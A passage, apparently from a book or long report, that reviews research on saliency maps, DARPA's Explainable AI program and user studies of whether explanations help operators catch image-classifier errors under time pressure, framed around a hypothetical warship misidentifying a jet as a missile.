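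That is useful against an attack that otherwise fools the classifier most of the time. But if an enemy had altered one vehicle in a hundred, only about 8% of the alarms would be correct, even with the 86% version.

A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the first example, a flag raises the chance of an error from 1% to 15%, which is reason enough to zoom in or ask another ship but a poor reason to refuse to fire on an approaching missile. Errors tend to cluster, so several flags close together may be stronger evidence than one alone. If haze raises the error rate to one in five, most flags will mark real errors. But the monitor might also flag every hazy picture that the classifier labels correctly, as Rainey and colleagues' detector did with most of the noise-free simulations.

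### How software draws a saliency map

Saliency maps are meant to help with diagnosis as well as detection, and software usually computes them in one of two ways.

Gradient-based methods calculate, for each pixel, how much the score for "missile" would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. If the score were 3a + 0.5b − 2c, where a, b and c are the brightness of three pixels, the gradients would be 3, 0.5 and −2, and a map of their size would mark the first pixel most strongly. The software can compute the gradients for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network, which is fast enough for a live display.

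But a gradient only describes small changes. For example, a score might rise with a pixel's brightness until both reach 1 and then stay there. At a brightness of 5, a small change doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero and the map leaves the pixel blank, even though removing the pixel would lower the score from 1 to 0. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients as the picture gradually appears from a blank starting image.

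Perturbation-based methods change the picture and run the network again. The software might cover one patch at a time with a grey square and map how far the score for "missile" drops. If covering the jet's nose lowers the score from 91% to 88% and covering a glint on the water lowers it to 40%, the glint gets the brighter colour on the map. The method is easy to understand, but a picture of 640 by 480 pixels has 300 patches of 32 by 32, so at five milliseconds per patch the map takes a second and a half. The training data probably included no jets with grey squares on them, so the change in score may have little to do with what the square hides. And if two glints are each enough to produce the label, covering either one alone doesn't change the score.

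In a well-known demonstration of such methods, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. French recounts in *War and Technology* that the classifier then labelled new animals as wolves if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. A map that highlights the snow exposes this fault at once, while a confidence score wouldn't. However, the fault was unusually simple, and the researchers knew what to look for.

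### Whether the map reflects what the network learned

Most people will find a map convincing if it traces the outline of an aircraft, but a simple edge-detecting filter also traces outlines, without using the network.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so the maps should change. In the other, they trained a network on pictures with randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Plain gradients passed, as did Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces a coarse heat map from one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation, which passes back only positive gradients,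 largely failed because its maps hardly changed when the layers nearest the output were randomized.

Passing the weight test is weaker evidence than failing it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that completely uninformative maps can do well, because random noise also changes from one network to the next. The test can identify methods whose maps don't depend on the network, but it can't rank the methods that pass.

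In the reflector experiment, when the alarm sounded, Ye and colleagues used a version of guided backpropagation to produce a saliency map showing where the reflectors were. The map picked out between 69% and 94% of them. The method may have found the reflectors because they misled the classifier, or because they are distinctive spots that the method would highlight for almost any network. Running it on a network with random weights would help to separate these explanations. An operator who uses the map to learn why the label is wrong needs to know which explanation is right, though someone who only wants to find the reflectors may not.

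### One label, many maps

Maps can also change when the label doesn't. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) altered pictures too slightly for people to notice, and the map moved to other parts of the picture while the label stayed the same. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) used small changes to pictures to make the map match a pattern of their choice, with almost no effect on the network's output. They explained that the function a network computes can curve so sharply that a tiny change to the picture barely affects the score but turns the gradient in another direction. Smoothing the function made the maps harder to manipulate.

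Both teams searched for these alterations, so their results don't show how often ordinary sensor noise would have the same effect. They also mean that an enemy who can influence the picture might be able to make the network produce a wrong label while the map still looks reassuring.

Better methods can't remove every problem of this kind. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for flexible models such as neural networks, methods with two properties designers often want, completeness and linearity, can be no better than random guessing at revealing how the model would respond to certain changes in the input. A method is complete if its credits for all the features add up to the difference between the model's score for the picture and its score for a baseline, such as a blank picture. It is linear if its credits for the sum of two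 models equal the sum of its credits for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, both widely used, have both properties.

Two models with a single feature show how this can happen. One computes x and the other computes 4x − 3x². Both give 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at x = 1, so a complete method must credit the feature with exactly 1 in both cases. But if x rises slightly above 1, the first model's score goes up and the second model's goes down. Someone who takes the credit to mean that more of this feature makes the missile label stronger is right about the first model and wrong about the second, and can't use the credit to tell the two apart.

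The theorem's main lesson is that a saliency map can't be trusted for answering a question about the network unless it has been tested on that question. The theorem doesn't imply that complete and linear methods always mislead, and it doesn't cover every saliency method. Plain gradients, for instance, are not complete, and they give the right direction in this example, although only for small changes.

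Even a faithful map might not reveal an error, since it may highlight a jet mislabelled as a missile just as it would a real missile. Tests without people also cannot establish how useful a map is. Müller (2024) reports in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* that automated measures of a map's quality typically disagree with the results of tests with people.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a specific question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. On the cruiser, that could mean removing the glint from the picture and checking whether the label is still "missile". The software could do this in a fraction of a second, but somebody would first have to suspect that the glint had affected the label.

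## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2017–2021

The eleven technical teams in DARPA's Explainable AI program tested their explanations on about 12,700 people. But DARPA designed the program mainly for people who would study explanations before or after a mission, not for operators with seconds to judge a track.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, in August 2016. In early AI systems, programmers had written the reasoning as logical steps, so the software could list the steps behind each conclusion. The call describes these systems as too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Systems that learned from data worked better but were harder to understand. DARPA wanted new learning systems that stayed accurate and that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage".

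DARPA's Explainable AI program suggested three approaches to making AI systems easier to understand. Developers could design or train a neural network so that its internal features matched things people have names for, such as wheels or wings. They could replace the network with something easier to read, such as a short list of rules learned from data. Or they could treat the network as a black box, observe how it responds to many inputs, and fit a simpler model to its answers.

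Fitting a simpler model is convenient because it works with almost any classifier, but it could mislead an operator when the network fails. Suppose the simpler model gives the same label as the network for 95 pictures out of 100. For the other five, it explains a label the network didn't give, and these may well include the unusual cases in which the network is wrong.

Teams could work on data analytics, autonomy or both. In data analytics, software picks items out of large amounts of video, text and other data, and an intelligence analyst decides which to pursue. In autonomy, an operator directs a simulated vehicle, such as a drone, that has learned by trial and error to carry out missions.

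David Gunning, the program manager, briefed potential bidders the day after the call came out. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) expected each team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. At that rate, eleven teams would cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years.

### When the operator would see the explanation

In Gunning's briefing, the analyst gets an explanation with each recommendation, while the drone operator gets one "in an after-action review" and uses it to decide which future tasks to give the drone. The call describes the drone operator as a "test operator" who tries out a new system to work out how and when to use it, sometimes for missions its designers did not foresee.

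DARPA kept to this idea. Gunning's public update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), repeated the plan for an after-action review. The managers' retrospective in *Applied AI Letters*, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), still refers to an operator who needs to understand a system to use it appropriately in future missions.

DARPA wanted the systems to explain their decisions "while the user is performing related domain tasks". But the drone operator's task was to plan future missions, so an explanation given during that task could still come too late to affect the flight it described.

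This operator is like the imaginary cruiser's crew deciding after ten minutes how far to trust the next label, or its officers choosing settings before a deployment. The analyst's job is closer to catching a wrong label as it appears. According to the call, analysts must filter out false alarms and notice when changes in the data make an algorithm less reliable. But an analyst can usually put a doubtful item aside for an hour, which an operator facing a possible missile can't do.

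Gunning's briefing also proposed measuring users' satisfaction, their mental model of the system, their performance on the task, their trust, and "correctability". Gunning marked correctability, which included identifying errors, as "Extra Credit". According to the call, correcting a system's mistakes would be beyond most machine learning of the time. An analyst who rejects false alarms will do better on the task, so the performance measure would partly reflect how users handled errors, but a team could meet the program's main aims without ever counting correct rejections.

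### The eleven teams and the psychologists

Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe what the teams were building in the first phase.

| Team leader | Problem area | Approach and early test material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UC Berkeley | Both | Explanations drawn from the network or adapted to the user's beliefs; driving, a strategy game, questions about images |
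| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiments on a trained network that reveal causes, told as a narrative; pedestrian detection, an Atari game |
| UCLA | Both | Diagrams of how the system interprets a scene, explained in dialogue; camera networks, simulated robots |
| Oregon State | Autonomy | Visual and written explanations for test pilots; a strategy game |
| PARC | Autonomy | Maps that divide a simulated drone's flight into explainable segments |
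| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | Explanations of systems that learn by trial and error; Atari games, mobile robots |
| SRI International | Data analytics | Answers about images and films, with the visual evidence marked |
| Raytheon BBN | Data analytics | Answers about images, with highlighted regions, similar cases and reasons against the alternatives |
| UT Dallas | Data analytics | Readable probability models; cooking and laboratory videos |
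| Texas A&M | Data analytics | Simple models that mimic a network; social media, news, images |
| Rutgers | Data analytics | Training examples chosen to teach the user how a model decides; images, text |

None of these early test problems required a person to approve or stop a weapon's shot. PARC's plans came closest to military use, because PARC intended to have drone operators and analysts evaluate its system.

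A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. In its account, an explanation changes the user's mental model of the system, a better mental model improves performance, and the user comes to trust the system to the right degree. The team proposed measuring each of these separately, because success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. Users' reports that an explanation was clear are weak evidence that they understood it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) notes that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems.

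DARPA also wanted IHMC to turn its theory into a computer model that could predict how well an explanation would work. The retrospective says this proved "a bridge too far". Without such a model, a navy has to test a new display on people to find out whether it will help its operators.

### How the program tested explanations

The Naval Research Laboratory was the program's independent evaluator. Its plan for the first round had four conditions: a new system with full explanations, the same system with partial explanations, the same system with none, and a standard system that could not explain its outputs.

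Comparing the new system with and without explanations measures the effect of the explanations. The standard system provides a second comparison because making a network explainable might make it less accurate. Suppose people made 80 correct decisions out of 100 using the new system without explanations, 85 using it with explanations, and 88 using the standard system. The explanations would have helped, but people would still have done better with the standard system.

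DARPA originally planned for the teams to spend 18 months on problems of their own choosing and then 30 months on common problems set by the evaluator. According to the retrospective, DARPA dropped the common problems so that the teams could explore many domains. The teams tried explanations on tasks as different as X-ray diagnosis and drone flight, so a difference between two teams' results could come from the explanations, the users or the task. The program therefore couldn't establish which kind of explanation works best.

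The evaluators also scored how well the teams had designed their user studies. These scores are useful for deciding how far to believe a result, but they don't measure how well the explanations worked. A well-designed study could find that the explanations had no effect.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Turek, the program's later manager, puts the number of participants at 12,700. About 10,800 of them, or 85%, did the experiments unsupervised, for example on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. A large sample makes it easier to detect a small effect but doesn't make the participants more like weapon operators. Gunning had told bidders from the start that "surrogate users" would test the systems.

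### Experiments on finding and predicting mistakes

Of the program's teams, Oregon State's most directly tested whether people could find faults in an AI system. It adapted the after-action review, a US military debriefing method, into a procedure for assessing AI. Users learn the rules and the system's objectives, examine what the system did, and consider why any faults occurred. In one experiment, people who followed the procedure identified significantly more faults, and did so more precisely, according to *How Far Are We?* (2023), a later study of students using ChatGPT for software engineering.

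The gain in precision suggests that these people weren't just more suspicious. The result supports using a structured review, but not necessarily any particular explanation. A crew could use such a review after an engagement to decide whether to keep trusting its classifier, but would have no time for one while a missile was approaching.

Carnegie Mellon's team worked on "poisoned" classifiers, which someone has secretly tampered with so that a trigger in the picture, such as a small coloured patch, makes them give the wrong label. The team's tool generates altered pictures that suggest what the trigger might be. The user crops out a suspicious patch or copies its colour, adds it to other pictures, and checks whether the classifier's labels for them change. Turek reports that a person with the tool did better than the automated systems available in September 2020.

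This is full diagnosis, because the user works out why the labels are wrong and confirms it by experiment. But the user has time to try one trigger after another because the classifier isn't in use. Turek recommends that automated systems screen classifiers first and that people then examine the suspicious ones. That could keep a poisoned classifier from being installed on a ship, but it wouldn't help a crew already relying on one.

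The Rutgers team and GE Healthcare tested explanations on radiologists, who were experts in the task. Their software classified chest images as showing pneumothorax (collapsed lung) or not. To explain its answer, it displayed other images it had classified, chosen to teach the radiologist how it classified them. The radiologists predicted the software's answer more accurately than they identified pneumothorax themselves.

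A radiologist may be able to predict the software's answers without knowing which are wrong. Suppose the software misreads 10 images out of 100 and she correctly predicts all 100 answers. She still won't know which 10 are wrong unless she can judge the condition independently. Her predictions would be more useful for planning, because she might learn which kinds of image the software handles badly and read those herself.

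Predictions can also be a poor measure of understanding. Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, three of whom are linked to Oregon State, warn that traditional ways of scoring them can mislead. Suppose a drone can pass a hill on either side almost equally well. A user who predicts the wrong side may understand the drone very well, but would get the same score as someone who expected it to fly into the hill. In a study with 69 participants, they measured "loss in value" instead to work out which users the explanations helped and when.

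None of these experiments resembled the decision about the "missile" track. No published evaluation from the program appears to have given people only seconds to decide or to have used serving weapon operators. Turek's summary of the user studies doesn't mention either condition or the drone operators in PARC's plan. The program's results therefore can't establish whether explanations help operators under that kind of pressure.

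### What the managers concluded

Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. This gives manufacturers a reason to offer explanations, but people can like a display that doesn't improve their decisions.

Two of his other conclusions are more relevant to weapons. Explanations improved performance only if the task was difficult enough for people to need them, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations are therefore most promising for people who have a hard problem and enough time to think about it. The operator with the "missile" track has a hard problem, but studying an explanation would take attention away from the radio, the other tracks and the clock.

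The most encouraging conclusion is that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and especially in unusual cases. But the value of explanations, like that of automatic alarms, depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose explanations lead people to refuse an extra 10 in every 100 wrong recommendations, but also an extra 1 in every 100 correct ones. In an experiment with 1,000 recommendations, 200 of them wrong, people would catch 20 more errors and refuse 8 more correct recommendations. If only one of the 1,000 were wrong, they would refuse about 10 more correct recommendations for a one-in-ten chance of catching an error they would otherwise have missed. That might still be worthwhile if the error would kill a friendly pilot and refusing correct recommendations did little harm, but not if each refusal let a real missile through.

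Turek also concludes that people trusted a system significantly more if they could give it advice as well as receive explanations. In Berkeley's work on self-driving cars, users wrote rules in plain language and the car changed its behaviour. Turek reports that this also made the cars safer. The safety gain matters more than the increase in trust, because the Patriot crews of 2003 already trusted their system and their trust was part of the problem.

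Turek's presentation included a result that didn't depend on people. Berkeley's "guided zoom" uses an explanation method to find the parts of a picture that led the network to its label, then compares them with the evidence for that label in the training pictures. If they don't match, it can change the label. This raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% on types of aircraft and from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, removing about 11% of the mistakes on aircraft and 15% on birds. The gain is modest, but it requires no attention from the operator. Explanation methods might help weapon operators more as automatic checks than as explanations to read.

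### Criticism from inside and outside the program

The Charles River team reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) that many systems that had learned by trial and error seemed to perform very well but were extremely brittle and couldn't usefully be explained. If a system has no consistent strategy, a short explanation would have to describe one that doesn't exist, and a user who believed it would expect the system to handle situations that it can't.

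Druce and colleagues also found that people formed "fantastically wrong mental models" of AI systems and often held on to them, much as the Three Mile Island crew kept reading a hot pipe as the sign of an old leak. If an explanation arrives after the operator has settled on a theory, the operator may have to give up that theory first, which is hard to do in a few seconds. Druce and colleagues still thought explanations could work, but only if designers tailored them closely to the situation. They also found that causal models allowed for rich explanations, though it wasn't always obvious how to present them.

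*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) criticises the whole field for confusing correlation with causation. The methods it criticises include LIME, which fits a simple model to a black-box classifier's outputs and which the 2016 call had cited as a promising example. It argues that explanations can mislead by highlighting features that have no statistical relationship with what the classifier is meant to predict.

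This is a serious problem for a scientist who uses such an explanation to learn about the world. It matters less for someone looking for the classifier's mistakes, because a highlighted glint on the water can show that the label is unreliable. But the operator could wrongly treat the glint as evidence about the object. The criticism also applies less to the Charles River team, which tested causes by adding or removing a concept and checking how the network's output changed.

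### What followed

The teams' software went into the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), a public collection of the program's code and research. One of its packages generates saliency maps for image classifiers. These maps are most useful to engineers who have time to examine many of a classifier's mistakes before a navy installs it.

DARPA has also tried approaches to reliability that depend less on explaining individual decisions. Its Competency-Aware Machine Learning program, announced in 2019, aimed to build systems that assess how well they can do a task under particular conditions and report this in terms people understand. On the cruiser, such a system might warn that the classifier is unreliable in haze. Operators would read this warning faster than an explanation, but the self-assessment could fail in unfamiliar conditions, just as confidence scores do.

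In his presentation, Turek also discussed how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer. He proposed comparing an AI system's choices with those of a group of human decision-makers. He later managed In the Moment, a program that DARPA announced in 2022 to develop this idea, with battlefield medical triage as a test case.

In 2024 DARPA announced AI Quantified, under Patrick Shafto, who had led the Rutgers team. The program's goal is to develop mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do. If it succeeds, a navy might learn before deployment, rather than during an attack, that its classifier confuses approaching jets with missiles in haze. But the guarantees would hold only under stated conditions, and the crew would still have to notice when those conditions no longer applied.

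## Experiments with people who use saliency maps to catch errors

DARPA's managers concluded that explanations helped people more when the AI was wrong, but experiments on saliency maps are less encouraging. The maps sometimes help people discover that a classifier is using the wrong part of a picture, but they rarely help people decide what a particular picture shows.

### What 68 studies found

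Müller searched the literature in February 2024 for studies that measured how saliency maps affect people's performance, rather than how much people like them. The search found 68 studies in 52 publications, and 47 of the studies included a comparison without maps. Of those 47, 26 found a benefit in at least one condition, 33 found no effect in at least one, and 14 found harm. These counts add up to more than 47 because one study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another, so they don't measure how well maps work overall.

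Many of the studies were also weak. Only about half reported statistical tests. At least 42 used laypeople, and six used experts in the subject of the pictures. Most measured accuracy, which can't by itself show whether people judged better or were more willing to accept the AI's advice. Only nine measured how often people agreed with the AI.

According to Müller, the results depended mainly on the task. Maps helped most consistently when people had to judge the AI, especially whether it relied on something irrelevant, and were much less useful when people had to judge the picture. In one study by Nguyen and colleagues, maps didn't help people decide whether everyday objects matched a label. When the pictures showed similar dog breeds and were altered to fool the classifier, people did worse with maps than without them. Müller suspects that the maps made people who didn't know the breeds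 more likely to accept the classifier's wrong answers.

The effect of the maps also depended on whether the classifier's answer was right. In tasks about the AI, maps mostly helped when the answer was wrong, but in tasks about the picture they helped only when it was right. Doctors who graded photographs for diabetic eye disease did better with maps when the disease was present, but the maps also led them to diagnose it in healthy eyes.

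The study closest to military work tested experts on sonar images of mines. Saliency maps didn't make the experts more accurate, and Müller lists the study among three in which maps slowed people down or overloaded them.

It isn't obvious which pattern would apply to an operator looking at a picture labelled "missile". Müller concedes that the line between the two kinds of task is thin. People do much the same thing when they decide whether a picture matches a given word as when they decide whether to accept an AI's label for it, but the first counts as a task about the picture and the second as a task about the AI. The operator has to judge the label by working out what the object is, so may not get the benefits found in tasks about the AI.

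*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) measured trust and preference. A training method that produced smoother maps raised participants' average trust rating from 2.0 to 3.1, and 58% of participants preferred the smoother maps. But in one experiment in Müller's review, well-placed maps led people to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. *EPIC* (2025), which explains labels with typical parts of objects instead of heat maps, measured how often people agreed with right answers and disagreed with wrong ones. Its main positive result is that people recognised right answers more often than they would have by guessing, but an operator already accepts most right answers.

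### Where the network looked and why it was wrong

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment by Colin, Fel and colleagues that helps explain when saliency maps work. The researchers recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk. Participants studied five pictures along with an image classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. During the study phase, some participants saw saliency maps, some saw no maps, and a control group saw maps that highlighted whatever stood out in the picture, calculated without using the classifier.

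Müller compares three problems that participants worked on. Saliency maps helped people predict the answers of a biased classifier. They also helped with a classifier that had learned to distinguish two very similar types of leaf, but not with one that often confused two similar species of fox. People predicted worse with the control maps than with no maps, so an explanation that merely looks plausible can do harm.

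Müller suggests that a saliency map shows which part of an image influenced the classifier, but not what the classifier detected there. If the classifier relies on the background, the map highlights the background, which is a clue to the error. If it confuses two kinds of fox, the map highlights the fox whether the answer is right or wrong, so people learn nothing from it.

This distinction matters for diagnosis, and Shen and Huang tested it fairly directly in 2020 by asking people to guess which wrong label a classifier had given a picture. Overall, saliency maps made their guesses worse. This happened both when the classifier had confused things that looked alike and when something in the background had misled it, although maps ought to be most useful in the second case. So a highlighted background doesn't always lead people to the right explanation.

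Saliency maps can help with one kind of error and do harm with another, and an average can hide this. Suppose an operator on the cruiser rejects 30 of 100 wrong labels without maps. With maps, the operator rejects 15 more of the wrong labels that involve glints but accepts 10 more of those where a jet looks like a missile, because a bright patch on the object itself is reassuring. The total rejected rises to 35, and a researcher who reported only that total would conclude that the maps had helped.

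### Can people reject a defective classifier?

Catching a bad classifier should be easier than catching a single bad label, because people can look at several of its answers and take their time. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to imagine they were quality testers at a company selling software that identifies animals. The participants saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the classifier's labels and saliency maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

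One classifier was sound, and each of the others had a different defect. One had learned from mislabelled pictures, one had random numbers in place of the weights in its top layer, one received pictures of breeds it had not been trained on, and one had learned to rely on the background. In a related test, the researchers placed every bird in the training pictures against sky and every dog against bamboo. The resulting network could sort pictures of empty sky and empty bamboo with 97% accuracy, so it could clearly classify by background alone.

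People gave the classifier without defects median ratings of 3 or 4, depending on the type of map. They rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, giving it medians of 1 or 2, but mostly because they could see that its answers were wrong. They also relied on the classifiers' answers to reject the one with random weights and the one that received unfamiliar breeds.

The classifier that relied on backgrounds got medians of 2 or 3. Most participants noticed that its maps didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, but they weren't sure what to conclude from this, and some still recommended the classifier.

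Everyone in this experiment saw maps, so it can't establish whether people would have done worse without them. The participants could also recognise dogs, and Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know the subject might rely less on the labels. An operator looking at a few blurred pixels may be in that position.

The follow-up study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), added a comparison without explanations. The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned only one of two groups that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant signal. They counted a classifier as defective only if it switched to a particular label more than 85% of the time when they added the signal to a picture.

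Some participants saw maps made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps from many slightly noisy copies of a picture. Others saw either scores for how much the label depended on named concepts or the training pictures that had most influenced the answer. The table shows the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Defective, no warning | Sound, warning | Defective, warning |
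| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the defective classifier. Adebayo and colleagues therefore doubt that the other explanations work. Müller counts the same experiment as evidence that saliency maps help, because people who saw them were less willing to recommend the defective classifier.

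The table supports both readings. With maps, people rated the defective classifier one point below the sound one, whether or not they had been warned. Without explanations, they rated it the same as the sound one or higher. The maps therefore seem to have done more than make people generally suspicious. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, neither for nor against installation, and a navy with that view might well install a defective classifier. Among people who had been warned, the difference between those who saw maps and those who saw no explanation also wasn't statistically significant.

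The maps can also raise false alarms. In another part of the study, the researchers trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, and made some of them rely on a hospital tag. They compared each network's map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The average score was between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, for networks that relied on the tag, and between 0.46 and 0.61 for sound networks. A bright patch on the tag is therefore only modest evidence that a network uses it.

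*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the study's pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a way to measure how well explanations reveal an irrelevant signal that nobody knew about beforehand, and argues that some explanations may do this effectively. The measure could identify methods worth testing on people, but a difference that software can measure may be too subtle for a person to notice.

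### Why people accept advice without checking it

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people often accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. An explanation makes little difference if checking with it takes about as much work as doing the task unaided, but people should catch more errors if it makes checking much easier.

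As a simplification, checking an AI's advice is worthwhile if p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is the value of catching the error, and c is the effort of checking, in the same units as L. Suppose an AI that recommends routes through mazes is wrong 20% of the time, and each correct answer earns 50 cents. A check that always catches and corrects the error is worth 10 cents on average. Someone who finds solving the maze unaided as unpleasant as losing 15 cents will accept the advice without checking. If tracing a highlighted route is only as unpleasant as losing 3 cents, the same person will check. If each correct answer earned only 1 cent, even tracing the route wouldn't be worthwhile.

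Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people. In the first, 340 participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended the right exit 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone found it. Half the participants saw only the recommendation, and the other half also saw the route highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

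The highlighted route didn't reduce acceptance of wrong answers in small or medium mazes. In large mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the route accepted clearly fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the recommendation. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help in mazes of any size, presumably because following them was too much work. In another of the studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for a correct answer was 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

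In the most striking result, a group of 15 people who saw the route turn blue after it crossed a wall accepted none of the wrong answers. But software that can mark the exact point where its route becomes illegal already has the information needed to reject the route. A classifier that has misidentified a jet as a missile usually lacks such information. With that information, it could withdraw the label without the operator having to study a saliency map.

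*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A heat map offers no similar check, since a bright patch on an object's nose doesn't show that the object is a missile.

Their review lists 29 results from experiments on AI advice. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's advice, people and AI together did better than either alone. The other 24 showed no clear sign that explanations had produced such an improvement. Both image-classification studies with saliency maps were among these 24. The pattern fits their theory very well, perhaps partly because they sorted the studies themselves after the results were known. The five verifiable cases also involved only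 mazes and questions answered in text.

### What the account predicts when seconds are short

Vasconcelos and colleagues include time among the drawbacks of checking, but their experiments varied difficulty and pay, not deadlines. Applying their account to a weapon operator is therefore an inference.

A deadline makes unaided checking harder, so a very quick explanation could become more valuable, but a slow one becomes useless. Suppose an operator has ten seconds and needs six to examine the picture. If a saliency map takes three seconds to read and the operator must still examine the picture, the two steps take nine of the ten seconds. But if the operator needed 20 seconds to search a wide picture for a small object, and the map reduced this to five, the operator could finish a check that would otherwise take too long.

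This suggests that maps would help most when finding the object is the slow part. Research on visual cues supports this. Müller reports that correct highlights consistently help people find targets in tasks such as inspecting images, while misplaced highlights can be worse than none. But an operator who has found the object still has to decide whether it is a jet or a missile, and the highlight helps little with that.

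The account also explains why an operator might not check even when a mistake would be terrible. Catching an error that would kill a friendly crew is very valuable, but an operator who thinks the system is almost never wrong will expect little from a check. Checking also carries the risk that a real missile gets closer in the meantime. Training taught the Patriot crews of 2003 to trust the system and react quickly, which lowered their estimate of p, the chance of an error, and raised c, the downside of checking.

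### Maps for trained users, or before the weapon is in use

Defenders of saliency maps can reply that most experiments gave laypeople a few minutes with an unfamiliar display, and that people with more training might learn to recognise a suspicious map. One study offers some support for this. Experienced radiologists diagnosed fractures better with detailed maps than with coarse ones, while less experienced radiologists benefited more from an ordinary heat map than from one with special colours. Experts may therefore get more from a map designed for them.

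However, expertise generally hasn't been enough. Maps usually failed to help medical specialists classify images, and they didn't help the sonar experts. AI experts gained no more from the maps than laypeople did when classifying everyday objects. But expertise in mines or neural networks isn't the same as practice with a particular classifier's maps, and these results don't rule out a benefit from long training of that kind.

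Saliency maps could also help train crews. In two studies, learners who saw maps while practising telling similar categories apart were more accurate in a later test. A navy could use maps in the same way to teach crews which details distinguish an approaching jet from a missile. During an attack, the crew would then need only the picture, without a map.

The other reply is that saliency maps are most useful before deployment, when engineers can study a classifier's behavior without a deadline. Fok and Weld accept that explanations may be useful for this, since they criticize only their use in individual decisions. In interviews, professional developers said that maps helped them work out which features a classifier used and test where it was vulnerable. But some developers found an apparent problem in a few pictures and then stopped looking for other problems.

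Besides studying a classifier's saliency maps, engineers can compare its explanations with another classifier's or have people review the concepts it uses. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a design by Ribeiro and colleagues in which people see explanations for two classifiers that perform about equally well and choose the one they prefer. Only one has a known fault, so researchers can count how often people pick the sound one. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer-science graduate students marked which of an image classifier's concepts were irrelevant to its task. Engineers can learn from these marks what to remove, which a heat map over one picture may not show.

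Even before deployment, saliency maps work best when someone already has a suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers to confirm it by making maps for pictures that contain the suspected signal, using the label that the signal seems to produce. On the cruiser, that would mean examining pictures with a glint on the water that the classifier labels "missile". Haze would be harder to investigate because it covers much of the picture and has no clear outline. When the researchers trained networks to rely on a blurred background, which is similarly diffuse, none of the saliency methods reliably revealed that reliance.

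Engineers might still find that the classifier fails in haze by testing it on hazy pictures, with or without saliency maps. Someone would then need to warn the crew before they went to sea. The Patriot crews never received such a warning about their own system.

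## Experiments on reasoning and confidence displays under time pressure

Transparency displays give an operator more to check than saliency maps do, because they show how a decision aid reached its advice. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia tested such displays on people who had at most 30 seconds to accept or refuse each recommendation, and counted hits and correct rejections separately. The participants were choosing vehicles rather than identifying missiles, but like a weapon operator, they had to judge recommendations quickly and one at a time.

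### What a transparency display can show

Many designers follow the situation-awareness agent-based transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. A first-level display shows the aid's goals and intentions. The second level adds the reasons for the aid's advice, and the third adds the predicted result of following it. The model draws on Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, work out what it means and predict what will happen next.

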